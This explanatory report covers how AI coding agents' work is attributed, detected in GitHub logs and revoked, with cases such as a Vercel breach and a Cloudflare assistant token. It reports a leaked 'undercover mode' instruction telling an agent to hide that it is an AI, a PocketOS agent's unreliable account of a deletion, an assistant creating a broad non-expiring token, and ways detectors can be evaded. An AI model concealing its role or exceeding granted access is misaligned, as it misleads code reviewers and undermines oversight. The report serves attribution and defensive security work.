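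Claude now appears under its own name in GitHub's contributor lists. According to VelvetShark's guide *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author*, updated in November 2026, Claude Code still adds a co-author line by default, naming the model that made the commit, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

People also blame the co-author line for problems it did not cause. In March 2026, the web hosting company Vercel stopped deploying a user's project because it had detected a second collaborator, which the user's Hobby plan did not allow. The user, foro6polo-1101 (2026), assumed in *Vercel Hobby plan deployment blocked by Claude Code AI co-author attribution* that Vercel had mistaken Claude for a person. The user removed the commit with the co-author line, but the block stayed. A Vercel employee replied the next day that Claude had not caused it. Another GitHub account had committed to the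 project, but the employee could not reveal its full name.

The user had therefore deleted an accurate disclosure for nothing. Two other users later reported the same problem, one of them after Claude had pushed a commit. Nobody in the thread diagnosed their cases, and the explanation for the first project may not apply to them. The names on commits can have practical effects, since Vercel used them to decide whether a customer's website could be updated.

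### Agents' work under developers' names

In kody-w's case the pull request disclosed the agent, but GitHub still credited the developer with the code. Researchers who study agents face the same problem on a large scale. Many start with *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened in 116,211 repositories.

In *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to measure how advanced agents' Python code is. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attribute their work to human developers, so the researchers "could not precisely decide which commits were actually made by agents" and excluded both. Their finding that over 90% of the code used only basic Python therefore covers only Copilot, Cursor and Devin.

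The two agents they left out, Codex and Claude Code, opened about two thirds of the agent pull requests in AIDev's selection of popular projects. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to tell agents apart, counts 33,580 of these pull requests, 64.9% from Codex and 1.4% from Claude Code.

Claude Code's share is small partly because AIDev can recognize its pull requests only by the text it adds, such as "Generated with Claude Code". AIDev misses them if the developer deletes that text or turns it off. AIDev also labels some agent pull requests as human. Horikawa and colleagues report that 5.0% (about 330) of a sample of 6,618 pull requests labeled as human contained an explicit sign of an agent.

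Commit messages sometimes omit an AI agent's role deliberately. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published roughly 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the leak revealed AI tools concealing their role in the work. In *banning all Anthropic employees*, the open-source developer joeyh quotes an instruction headed "UNDERCOVER MODE" that told the agent never to include co-author lines or mention that it was an AI when working in public repositories.

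joeyh treated this as a rule for Anthropic's own staff and argued that projects should refuse their contributions. Many open-source projects require a Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement from contributors about where their code came from and their right to submit it, and joeyh considers a hidden agent a lie about the code's origin. The instruction also contrasts with what Anthropic's customers get, which is disclosure unless they turn it off.

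### Finding the commits that nobody labeled

Researchers can look for other traces. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) listed them in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* after reading agents' documentation and searching GitHub. The match counts below are approximate and date from October 20, 2025.

| Trace | Example | Matches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
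| Instruction file | CLAUDE.md | 110,000 | Somebody prepared the project for an agent, which may not have written any given commit |
| Name or address on a commit | Anthropic's no-reply address | 2.7 million | Users can turn it off |
| Branch name | Starts with "codex/" | 2.1 million | It applies to the pull request, and a person may have edited some of the commits |
| Label on a pull request | "codex" | 2.3 million | The same |

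Codex's email address appeared on only 305 commits, although its name appeared on millions of branches and labels. Claude Code's address appeared on millions of commits, but only 20,700 branches had its prefix. A researcher who searches only commits or only branches will therefore miss most of one agent's work.

Robbes and colleagues estimate that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of an agent by October 2025. More than 40% of those projects had no traces in their commits. Some may have set up an agent and never used it. Others may have switched attribution off, and the researchers found instruction files with a rule that the agent must never sign its commits.

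The traces also go out of date. AGENTS.md was originally the instruction file for Codex, but many agents now read it, so it no longer identifies a particular agent. Robbes and colleagues rejected another file name, CONVENTIONS.md, because most projects use it for advice to people. They expect any published list to go out of date quickly, so they started a shared one that researchers can update.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognize an agent's commits without any of these traces. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established projects, removed the agents' signatures from the text, then trained detectors on some projects and tested them on others. The best detector, when given a random agent commit and a random human commit, rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time.

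That result is less useful than it sounds because agents' commits were rare, making up 5.9% of the test set. Of every 1,000 commits, 59 would be agents', and the best detector would catch 29 of them and miss the other 30. It would also flag 59 commits written by people, so two out of three of its roughly 88 accusations would be false.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct detections. The researchers counted a commit as human if it had no recognized sign of AI and did not come from a known bot, so an unsigned agent commit would count as human. Detectors are useful because commit records don't reliably identify agents' work, but for the same reason their accuracy can't be measured exactly.

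The detectors identified agents mostly by the length of their commit messages. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, against 10 for people. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project and month, two of their detectors ranked the agent's commit as more likely to be the agent's only 54% and 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Anthropic could defeat such detectors by making Claude's messages shorter, and people's messages are also getting longer. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did about as well as the specially trained detectors on a smaller sample, so using a stronger model did not solve the problem.

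An accusation can also be impossible to settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines of code. No commit had an agent's signature, and nothing in the record shows who was right.

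### Whether agents should disclose themselves by default

A false attribution line can harm a particular person, such as the VS Code user worried about being fired, or Ben, who would have to answer for Ana's task. A missing line mostly harms readers, who trust the code as they would a colleague's own work.

A developer who sees a false AI credit line before committing can delete it in seconds, but nobody can reliably restore a missing one. This favors disclosing AI use by default, as Claude Code does, provided that the developer sees the line before the commit exists and the tool adds it only when AI has contributed something that remains in the commit. VS Code broke both conditions in April.

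Careless defaults also lead people to remove accurate credit lines. After the mix-up over Claude's address, Alissa V. told readers how to turn the line off altogether. The Vercel user removed a line that was accurate. Since Microsoft's reversal, VS Code credits Copilot only if the developer turns the setting on, even when Copilot wrote much of the code.

Readers learn little from even a correct co-author line. In *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant looked at a bug fix that named Claude Opus 4.8 as co-author and could not tell whether Claude or the human developer had found the bug. The participant suggested that "co-authored" was too vague. GitHub's own agent does better by linking its commits to a log of the session.

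The line is most useful to an incident investigator as a lead. If it names an agent, the next step is to ask the developer and look for the agent's session. If it names a colleague, the investigator should check who started the task before questioning that colleague. If the line is missing, an agent may or may not have taken part.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their involvement when they make the commit, in signed data that survives later editing. They also suggest that projects require contributors to disclose agent use and check for the disclosure automatically. Such a check can reject a commit that lacks a disclosure statement, but it cannot verify that the statement is true.

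Git AI's *AI Blame* describes a more detailed record. Git's "blame" command lists who last changed each line of a file. Git AI's version also lists agents, so one function can have lines by a developer, Claude Code and Cursor. The record presumably misses any agent that does not work with Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI. It would have shown the Python developers who wrote each line of the fix, but not who found the bug.

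## Reconstructing who acted from GitHub's logs

Commit messages can credit the wrong author, but investigators can also check GitHub's own records. For agents that GitHub recognizes, these records usually name both the agent and the person who started it. When an agent has used a developer's login, investigators must rely on smaller details, such as which token made a request and when, and may not be able to tell who acted in every case.

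### Agents that GitHub recognizes

Suppose a company finds a pull request from Copilot that nobody on the team expected. An enterprise owner, who administers the company's whole GitHub account, can search the audit log for Copilot's actions over the last 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains four fields in the entries:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| action | What the agent did | pull_request.create |
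| actor_is_agent | Whether the actor is an AI agent (always true in these entries) | true |
| agent_session_id | An identifier for the session that produced the event, if a session did | A string of letters and digits |
| user | The person who initiated the event | octocat |

Such an entry contains both names that delegation requires, with Copilot as the actor and the employee as the user. The session identifier lets an investigator collect everything Copilot did in one session, including actions nobody has complained about. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a view of the log that also picks out third-party agents that customers run through GitHub.

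An investigator can also start from the code. Copilot's commits name the requester as co-author, and since March 2026 each one has linked to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. In April, GitHub announced that the agent signs every commit, so altering the link invalidates the signature.

### Who can read the sessions

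The audit log covers agents' activity on GitHub's website, but not the prompts that users send to Copilot from their own computers. GitHub tells companies to build their own solution for those prompts, such as scripts that forward events from Copilot's command-line version.

In July 2026, GitHub made it easier for some customers to reconstruct who acted. It began to offer them the contents of Copilot sessions, including prompts, responses and tool calls. This covers sessions on GitHub's servers, on the command line and in code editors. Customers can have GitHub stream the data to their own monitoring systems, or they can request the last 48 hours of it. An administrator has to turn the feature on first.

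The streaming is available only to large customers that have either managed accounts, which the employer creates and controls, or a contract under which GitHub stores their data in a chosen region. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* still describes it as a preview. Each record contains the user's ID and the time, but GitHub cuts off very long prompts and responses to keep the record under 1 MB. Other customers can have Copilot report the user's account, the login name on the computer and the name of the machine, without any prompts. That would at least tell an investigator whether Copilot was running on a laptop or a server, but GitHub leaves this reporting off by default.

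These records do not identify agents that GitHub does not recognize. If Claude Code opens a pull request with a developer's saved login, GitHub receives a valid request from the developer's account. The actor_is_agent field, which GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists for ordinary events too, does not help because GitHub cannot set it correctly for an agent it cannot detect. A value of "false" would mean only that the account doesn't belong to a known agent.

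In October, GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) announced that GitHub now permanently records on each commit which account pushed it. Some Enterprise customers can try the feature. It helps with old commits, because the audit log keeps Git events for only seven days, but an agent that pushes with a developer's token still appears as the developer.

The same release has an optional rule that blocks a push unless the committer's email address belongs to the pusher. This stops an attacker from forging a colleague's name as committer. It would also block an agent that commits under its own name and pushes with a developer's token. The developer's easiest workaround would be to let the agent commit entirely under the developer's name, but that would remove a useful sign that an agent was involved. A better way is to name the agent as author and the developer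 as committer, since the rule checks only the committer.

### Six events under Ana's name

The following example is fictional. Ana, the developer from the earlier example about approvals, runs Claude Code on her laptop, where the agent uses the login she saved for GitHub's command-line program. She also has a personal access token that she created in March for a script that compiles reports. She keeps it in a .env file and in the settings for the agent's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers.

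One Thursday the security team asks Ana why her account copied two private repositories, billing and customers, that she doesn't work on. Both copies date from Tuesday of the previous week. The log has six entries under her name for that day:

| Time | Event | Credential | Client name | Network address | Agent's transcript on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | Approved Ben's pull request | None listed | Web browser | Office | No session open |
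| 10:14 | Pushed code to the pricing repository | Command-line login | Git | Office | Contains the push |
| 10:16 | Opened a pull request | Command-line login | GitHub's command-line program, marked as run by Claude Code | Office | Contains the command |
| 11:32 | Closed an old pull request | Command-line login | GitHub's command-line program, no marker | Office | Session open, no such command |
| 14:02 | Copied billing | Command-line login | Git | Office | Contains a setup script, started at 14:01 |
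| 23:40 | Downloaded customers | Personal access token | report-fetcher/1.0 | A hosting company | No session open |

Ana's company is better prepared than most because it has streamed its audit log to its own storage for months. Without the stream, the records of the push and the copying of billing would have disappeared from the log two days before anyone asked about them. Turning on streaming afterwards would not have recovered them, because a stream covers only activity from the day someone turns it on, according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*. GitHub also hides network addresses by default, but an enterprise owner who turns them on sees them for past events as well.

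The 8:50 approval is the easiest to attribute. GitHub includes token details only for actions taken outside its website, so an entry without them points to a browser logged in as Ana. An agent that can operate a browser could leave the same entry, but Ana's agent had no browser tool and no open session, so she almost certainly gave the approval herself.

The next four entries contain the same token hash, which proves that they all used one credential, but Ana and the agent both used it. A developer can create this overlap without noticing, even with GitHub's own agent. GitHub's *Command-line commands* explains that Copilot's command-line version looks for a token in the environment variables GH_TOKEN and GITHUB_TOKEN, where a developer may already keep one for other scripts. It also accepts the login from GitHub's ordinary command-line program.

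Two of these entries differ in the client name, which a program sends with each request. From version 2.89.0, released in 2026, GitHub's command-line program adds a marker to this name when an agent runs it, and the 10:16 pull request has the marker. GitLab's *Extend AI-agent detection in the User-Agent header* explains how GitLab's equivalent program recognizes an agent. For example, it looks for CLAUDECODE, an environment variable that Claude Code sets for the commands it runs. The marker therefore shows that the command ran in an environment an agent had set up, which normally means the agent ran it.

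Weaker signals can misidentify a person's command as an agent's. GitLab's proposal would also detect the terminal windows built into editors such as Cursor, where a developer may be typing. It gives these detections the suffix "-terminal" so that analysts don't confuse them with detections of agents.

The 11:32 entry has no marker, which suggests that Ana closed the pull request. This isn't proof, because the marker did not at first cover every command. GitHub's *Ensure `api` and `auth` commands record agentic invocations* describes a fix for one that sends requests directly to GitHub's API. An agent could also have used an older version of the program. But the transcript shows that the only session open at the time was editing files and ran no GitHub commands, so Ana probably closed it.

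Ana's transcript is the strongest evidence of who made the 10:14 push and opened the 10:16 pull request. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer, including the commands the agent ran and their output. A hidden comment in GitLab's proposal gives the location of one such file. In Ana's transcript, the 10:16 command returned the address of the new pull request. The same address appears in GitHub's log, so the agent opened the pull request.

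The push is harder to tie to the agent. The times in GitHub's log and the transcript match to within a second, which is good evidence if the laptop's clock was right. But Ana could have pushed something from another window at the same moment, so the investigator also compares the pushed commit's identifier with the one in the transcript. They match, so the agent made the push.

Ana controls the transcript file and could edit or delete it, and a command missing from it may have been run in another session that she has forgotten. The agent's explanations in the transcript are as unreliable as the account the PocketOS agent gave after the deletion, so the investigator should rely on the commands and their results.

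A company can rely less on the developer's copy by collecting transcripts centrally. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes a trial version of a dashboard that gathers sessions of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex from developers' machines. Someone has to install the collecting software on each machine first, so the dashboard would still miss agents on laptops without it.

### The two copies that nobody can assign

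At 14:01 the agent started the pricing project's setup script, which copies other repositories the project needs, including billing. Ana remembers running the same script after lunch, but not exactly when. The script skips any repository already on the laptop, so only one of the two runs copied billing. Both runs used the same token, client and network address. The transcript includes the command that started the script but not what the script did.

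It remains unclear whether Ana or the agent copied billing, but this hardly matters to the company because the copy went to the same laptop either way. It matters more whether the agent opened any of the files afterwards, which would have sent their contents to the model's provider. The transcript can show whether it did.

The customers download is more serious. It came from the hosting company's network address, which makes Ana's laptop unlikely and rules out her own script, since that runs on a computer in the office. The address fits one of the agent's cloud sessions. Ana started such a session that evening and deleted it, along with its transcript, the next morning. The address also fits a thief with a copy of the token.

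Attackers use stolen GitHub tokens in this way. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes such campaigns in *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026). The attackers used real employees' tokens, some of which the employees had published by mistake, and GitHub recorded the employees as the actors. The attackers also chose client names that resembled those of ordinary tools, such as GitHub-Commit-Fetcher/1.3. Datadog treats invented version numbers like "/1.0" as a warning sign, but it also finds that companies' own tools increasingly have similar names, partly because staff now have AI write small programs for them. A name like report-fetcher/1.0 could therefore belong to an attacker's program or to one that Ana's agent had just written.

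The security team can compare Ana's log entries with other users'. In one campaign, Datadog saw dozens of genuine users' accounts send requests to a single organization within a few minutes, a pattern that one person's entries could not have shown. If report-fetcher/1.0 also appears under Ben's name from the same address, theft becomes much more likely. The team learns little from finding it only under Ana's name, because a thief may have had only one token.

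Many real cases lack some of the details in this table. According to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise*, even after an owner turns on IP addresses, GitHub does not display them for a bot's actions or for some events in which the recorded actor is not the one who performed the action. If staff use their own personal accounts, the enterprise's log also omits their activity in the company's public repositories. Streams can contain duplicates, so two identical entries may describe a single download.

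### What depends on the answer

The log lists Ana as the person who downloaded the customers repository, so she has to explain the download. Her best evidence was in a session she deleted for ordinary reasons. An employee who had taken the data could just as easily blame the agent and say the same about the session, so a shared token makes it hard for an innocent developer to prove that the agent acted. The only fair conclusion is that we can't tell who downloaded the repository, but a manager who reads only the actor's name in the log would conclude that Ana did it.

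The answer determines the extent of the breach. If the agent downloaded the repository in a cloud session, the company has one copy to account for. If somebody stole the token, the company has to consider everything the token could read.

In September, GitHub (2026) gave enterprise owners an export of every credential that can reach their enterprise, with its owner, permissions, creation date and last use. Suppose the export shows that Ana's token can read 40 private repositories, and the log contains one download. The breach then covers at least one repository and at most 40. The log can't show that only one was read, because requests that read code through GitHub's API may be missing from it. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* notes that such requests appear only in a stream, and only if an owner has turned them on. Even then, GitHub streams only those it considers relevant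 to security.

*Agentic AI in the enterprise*, a security blog's guide to investigating agents, warns that investigators can often produce only a list of what the agent "could have touched". It describes a case from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which an employee steered their employer's AI assistant into collecting records that the employee's own account could not open. According to the blog, investigators could reconstruct this only because the employer had turned on detailed prompt logging months earlier, which was not the default. Without those logs, the assistant's requests would have looked legitimate because it was using access that the employer had given it.

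### A rule that requires unique users

The US security rule for electronic health records, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires the organizations it covers to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". They must also record and examine activity in systems that contain these records, and verify that a person or entity seeking access "is the one claimed".

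The rule covers only health care providers, insurers and similar bodies, along with the companies that handle health records for them. It applies only to their systems that contain or use those records. It would not apply to Ana's employer if that company sold pricing software to shops. It would cover a hospital's GitHub account if someone stored patient data there.

It is unclear whether a hospital would break the rule by letting agents borrow employees' logins. Oklahoma State University's *Unique User Identification* (2005), a policy based on the rule, requires each employee to use their own account on systems that hold health records. A hospital could meet that requirement even if every employee's agent worked under the employee's account. The text does not require log entries to distinguish a person from a program acting for that person.

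The duty to verify identity is harder to reconcile with a borrowed login, because an agent that presents Ana's token is in effect claiming to be Ana. A hospital could reply that the agent is only Ana's tool, like her web browser, but that argument is weaker when the agent chooses which records to open. The rule also limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights, so it already allows for a program with its own rights. This section was last amended in 2013, long before such agents existed, and its wording does not settle the question.

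A hospital could give the agent its own account for safety, but if several nurses shared the agent, a log that named only the agent would not show which nurse had asked to see a patient's file.

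## Revoking an agent's access: the Cloudflare token and the Vercel breach

Ana's company can revoke her token without knowing whether the agent or a thief used it to download the customers repository, but this will also stop her report script, which uses the same token. The company at least knows the token exists. A Cloudflare customer learned only by chance that an AI feature had created a token, and the hosting company Vercel had to trace a breach back to an AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account. A security firm has also shown how an employee's personal Claude account can keep a connection to the company's Slack.

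### A token the customer had not created

Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites and delivers their pages faster. Customers manage their sites through a dashboard, which has an AI assistant behind a button labeled "Ask AI". *Cloudflare's "Ask AI" created an API token with read access* (frr149, 2026) describes how frr149 reviewed the account's tokens and found an unfamiliar one named "Cloudflare Agent Token - 2026-04-28". The assistant had created it three weeks earlier.

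The token had more than 160 read-only permissions across all the customer's accounts, websites and users, covering logs, billing, personal information and security settings. It had no expiry date, so it would have worked until someone deleted it. frr149 concedes that the token was read-only, belonged to Cloudflare's own product and could be revoked, but argues that this doesn't help a customer who doesn't know to look for it. frr149 thinks an assistant answering a question needs access only for that question and that conversation.

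Cloudflare does protect the keys of its assistant, officially called Agent Lee, better than PocketOS protected its token. *Introducing Agent Lee*, a post by Czajkowski, Somaiah and Wilmoth, explains that the keys stay on Cloudflare's servers, where a separate program adds them to the model's requests, much as in Anthropic's proxy design. Requests that only read data go through at once, but changes wait for the customer's approval.

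The token's permissions were still broader than the assistant's stated limits. According to *Agent Lee*, Cloudflare's manual for the assistant, the assistant cannot access billing history, API tokens or raw logs, but the token had permission to read billing data, token records and logs. The assistant's own software therefore seems to impose those limits, and they would not have stopped someone who had copied the token. The manual, last updated in August, does not mention that the assistant creates a token. Cloudflare does not appear to have replied to the post publicly.

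Most of Cloudflare's tools for managing access would not have covered this token. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, in *Securing non-human identities*, describe a new page where customers can see and disconnect outside applications, but the assistant's token was in a different list, with the customer's API tokens. Cloudflare also revokes any of its tokens that GitHub finds in a public repository, which doesn't help with a token that was forgotten but never leaked. The most useful detail for a forgotten token is the date of its last use, which Cloudflare records.

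The token would probably have stopped working if the customer had left the account. *UserApiToken*, part of the manual for the cloud setup tool Alchemy, explains that Cloudflare revokes a user's own tokens when that user leaves the account. Tokens that belong to the account keep working, so the manual recommends them for automated jobs.

### Why a borrowed credential is harder to revoke

If only the agent uses a credential, an administrator can cancel it without interrupting anyone's work. Cancelling a credential borrowed from a person may also stop that person's scripts. *API tokens*, a page in Lens' software manual, warns that replacing a shared token means coordinating everything that uses it at once, and recommends one token per job. A team that does not know what uses a token has a reason to put off revoking it, even during an incident.

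Suspending the person's whole account is quicker, but it locks people out of the tools they need to investigate, as Pan notes in *The Ghost Employee in Your Audit Log*. Pan wants services to cancel the agent's access and leave the person's alone, which requires the services to recognize the agent as a separate party.

Cancelling a token at the service that issued it disables every copy. People who mean to do this often delete a file containing the token instead, because the file is what they can see, but that removes only one copy.

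A credential may also have been used to create others. Cloudflare's *Create tokens via API* describes a token that customers can use to create more tokens. Anyone who revokes such a token should check which tokens it created.

A running agent can also keep its access for a while. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so changing the password does not disconnect an agent that is already connected. Someone has to end the connection or stop the agent.

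How these problems combine depends on the type of credential:

| Credential | How someone ends it early | What can continue afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub personal access token | The owner deletes it, or an organization blocks it from its own projects | SSH keys created with it, in some cases |
| OAuth approval for an application | The user or an administrator withdraws it | Access tokens already issued, on services that accept them until they expire |
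| GitHub deploy key (an SSH key for a single repository) | An administrator of the repository deletes it | Nothing through that key, but it stays valid if the person who added it leaves |
| Temporary AWS credentials | An administrator makes the role refuse all sessions opened before a certain time | New sessions, if the agent still has the login that opened the old ones |

The AWS method stops everyone who was working under the role. If an agent shares the role with twenty engineers, all twenty have to start new sessions. The agent can also start a new session if it can still use an engineer's login.

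### When access really ends

An OAuth approval usually produces two tokens. The program sends the access token with each request, and this token often lasts about an hour. It uses the refresh token only to get new access tokens, and the refresh token can last for weeks or longer. The program can therefore keep working long after the user has stopped thinking about it.

Suppose that at 9:00 on June 1, Ana approves an agent for her company's document service. The access tokens last one hour and the refresh token lasts 30 days. The agent gets a new access token five minutes before the old one expires. The service accepts an access token until it expires, even if someone has withdrawn the approval. That morning Ana also starts a cloud session, which receives a copy of the refresh token, and forgets about the session. At 14:00 she decides to cut the agent off.

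| Time | What happens | What still works | When access ends if Ana does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Ana closes the agent on her laptop | The tokens saved on the laptop and in the cloud session | July 1, just before 10:00 |
| 14:05 | She deletes the tokens from the laptop | The cloud session's copies | July 1, just before 10:00 |
| 14:20 | The cloud session gets a new access token | The cloud session's copies | July 1, just before 10:00 |
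| 14:40 | Ana withdraws the approval on the service's website | The access token from 14:20 | 15:20 |
| 15:20 | That access token expires | Nothing | Access has ended |

The refresh token expires at 9:00 on July 1, but an access token obtained a minute earlier would work for almost another hour. Closing the agent and deleting its files therefore left 30 days of access in place. If Ana had withdrawn the approval first, at 14:00, access would have ended by 14:35, when the laptop's last access token expired.

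A service that checked on every request whether approval had been withdrawn would have ended access at 14:40. Some services replace the refresh token each time a program uses it and treat any later use of the old one as a sign of theft. Such a service would have detected the cloud session and the laptop sharing one refresh token.

Ana's steps might not cancel a credential that the agent had created for itself. If the agent had used its access at 13:00 to create an API key with no expiry date, withdrawing the approval would stop that key only if the service had linked the key to the approval. The steps also wouldn't delete documents the agent had already copied.

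### What Vercel and its customers had to revoke

Vercel's problem began when one employee approved a tool the company had never bought. In June 2025 the AI company Context.ai released an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and chose "Allow All". Context.ai adds that Vercel's Google settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions.

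In March 2026, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its AWS systems. It told one customer it had identified as affected and shut down the servers behind the office suite. But the intruder had probably already copied OAuth tokens for some of its users. Shutting down the servers did not cancel those tokens, because Google controls whether they work. Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel.

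According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's own systems. Vercel stores environment variables for its customers' websites, and customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back. The attacker read variables not marked sensitive, which can include database passwords and keys for other companies' services.

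One employee's approval had by now turned into a long list of things to revoke, and Vercel could cancel only some of them:

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it could not end |
|---|---|---|
| March | Context.ai shuts down the office suite's servers | Stolen copies of OAuth tokens |
| March 27 | Google removes Context.ai's browser extension from its store | Possibly, approvals that users had already given |
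| April 19 | Vercel publishes the application's identifier, so that other companies can look for it, and tells the customers it knows are affected to replace their secrets | Secrets that customers had not yet replaced |
| April 20 | Vercel announces that new variables will be sensitive by default | Access with secrets the attacker had already read |
| By April 23 | Vercel reports that it has found and notified more affected customers | Secrets those customers had not yet replaced |
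| October 16 | Vercel closes the incident, with all its remediation complete | |

The Hacker News (2026) reported the extension's removal and the change of default. In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security says that Google had also deleted the account behind the application. That would probably have stopped the remaining tokens from working, but Blasco gives no date for the deletion. Vercel has not published when it cut off the employee's Google and Vercel accounts, so outsiders can't tell how long the attacker could use them. Cancelling the Google token might not have ended a Vercel session the attacker had already opened.

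Customers had to do most of the remaining work themselves, because Vercel could not, for example, change the password of a customer's database at another company. Vercel warned them that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not disable a stolen secret, and told them to replace the secrets first. A customer who deleted the project first might also lose the list of secrets to replace.

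The security company Trend Micro first dated the attacker's move into the employee's Google account to late 2024 or early 2025, then changed this to March 2026. Customers relying on the first date would have had to check more than a year of activity. The later date agrees better with the research cited in The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*, which traces the attack to malware that infected a Context.ai employee's computer on February 17, about two months before Vercel's announcement.

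Trend Micro also mentions a customer who said OpenAI warned them on April 10, nine days before Vercel's bulletin, that a key had leaked. The claim comes from one person's post, and the key could have leaked some other way. If it came from Vercel, the attacker had begun collecting secrets at least nine days before Vercel publicly told customers to replace them.

Vercel found the additional victims by searching its records of network requests and variable reads. The search also found a few customer accounts with signs of a break-in that appeared unrelated to this incident, so Vercel had to decide which signs belonged to which attack.

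Vercel's bulletin describes an attacker using access that an employee had given to an AI tool. It does not mention any action by an agent, so it does not support Pan's use of the breach as a case in which people could not separate an employee's actions from an agent's. The breach does show that an approval given to an agent's maker can outlast the product it was for, and that the maker's security then matters as much as the agent's behavior.

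### A work connection in a personal account

Vercel's administrators could at least have looked for Context.ai among the applications connected to their Google accounts. But an employer may approve an AI tool, see it among its connected applications, and still not know whose account on that tool has access. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes how this can happen with Claude and Slack.

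Suppose Ben's employer has approved Claude's connection to Slack. Ben has a work Claude account and a private one. He adds the connection while logged in to the private one, and Slack asks him to approve Claude on a screen that looks the same for both accounts. Once he agrees, his private Claude account can read whatever the connection lets him read in the company's Slack. Ben could do this deliberately, or by mistake if he has both work and private browser windows open.

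Slack cannot tell the difference because Anthropic's servers make the connection, using one client identifier for all Claude users. The servers receive the token, link it to the Claude account Ben was using, store it and renew it. Slack knows that Ben approved Claude, but not which Claude account got the token.

The employer can still cut off the access, although Bold Security calls it permanent. Slack can reject the token, so withdrawing Claude's approval or closing Ben's Slack account when he leaves should cut off the private account. But the employer sees an approved tool connected by an employee who is allowed to use it, so it has no reason to act. If it does suspect something, it may have to disconnect Ben's work account as well, and he could then repeat the mistake.

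Cutting the connection also does not delete what Claude has already read. Messages quoted in Ben's private chats stay in his account's history, which he can open from any device after he leaves the company. Other tools connected to his private account may also have received them.

Bold Security does not report any company losing data this way. It concludes that only monitoring employees' computers can detect the problem, and it sells software that does this. It may be right about detection, given how the connection works, but Anthropic could probably prevent some cases. Anthropic knows which account is making the request, so it could show the account's email address and ask for confirmation before sending the user to Slack. This would catch most mistakes, but would not stop an employee who did it deliberately.

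### How many companies cut access off automatically

Delinea, which sells access-control software, surveyed IT and security leaders in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of them said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organizations remove it on a schedule, some leave it until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool.

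Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, so the 42% is about 950 people. All worked at organizations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. A separate survey covered 2,250 employees outside IT. Delinea advertises that its product controls what agents can do "and for how long", so it benefits from a finding that access lasts too long. Its press release also reports that 87% of IT leaders said an AI tool had gone beyond its intended access to sensitive data in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, a French article, explains that only three quarters of those leaders had confirmed it, or about 65% of all the IT leaders surveyed.

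The 42% figure means that someone at these companies has to remember to revoke access, not that the companies cannot revoke it. Clubic also reports that in half of cases the agent works with the rights of the person who started it. Removing those rights when the session ends would remove the person's too, unless the company gives the agent a separate, temporary credential. The published results do not show how often the two problems occur together.

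Even a company that revokes access promptly may not stop the agent at once. Some organizations in Delinea's survey could cancel credentials immediately but needed longer to end the agent's session. In a survey by Okta, which also sells identity software, an average of 26% of organizations said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, as did 50% of those with the most advanced controls (*Global CISO Insights 2026*). Okta asked how fast organizations could revoke access once someone had decided to, so its figures can't be compared directly with Delinea's.

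Deciding whose access to revoke takes time as well. Only 36% of the IT leaders in Delinea's survey could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it.

Agents can also keep running after the people who deployed them leave. In October, Delinea (2026) published a different survey, of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK, some of whom reported such agents. The press release describes them as "a sizable share" but gives no number. Lens recommends comparing the list of valid tokens with the list of automated jobs still running, which should reveal any token that no longer has an owner. frr149 found the Cloudflare token in that kind of review.

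## An agent with its own account: Claude Tag

When Ben connects Claude to his company's Slack, his employer may not be able to cut off his private account without also disconnecting his work account. Anthropic's Claude Tag avoids this problem by giving Claude its own accounts in shared Slack channels. An administrator sets up these accounts and can switch them off without affecting anyone's login.

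Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the product on June 23. Anyone in a channel where Claude is active can write @Claude to give it a task, and anyone else there can read the work and take over the conversation. Anthropic said at launch that an internal version created 65% of its product team's code. Claude Tag was still in public beta in early December.

### Which account Claude uses

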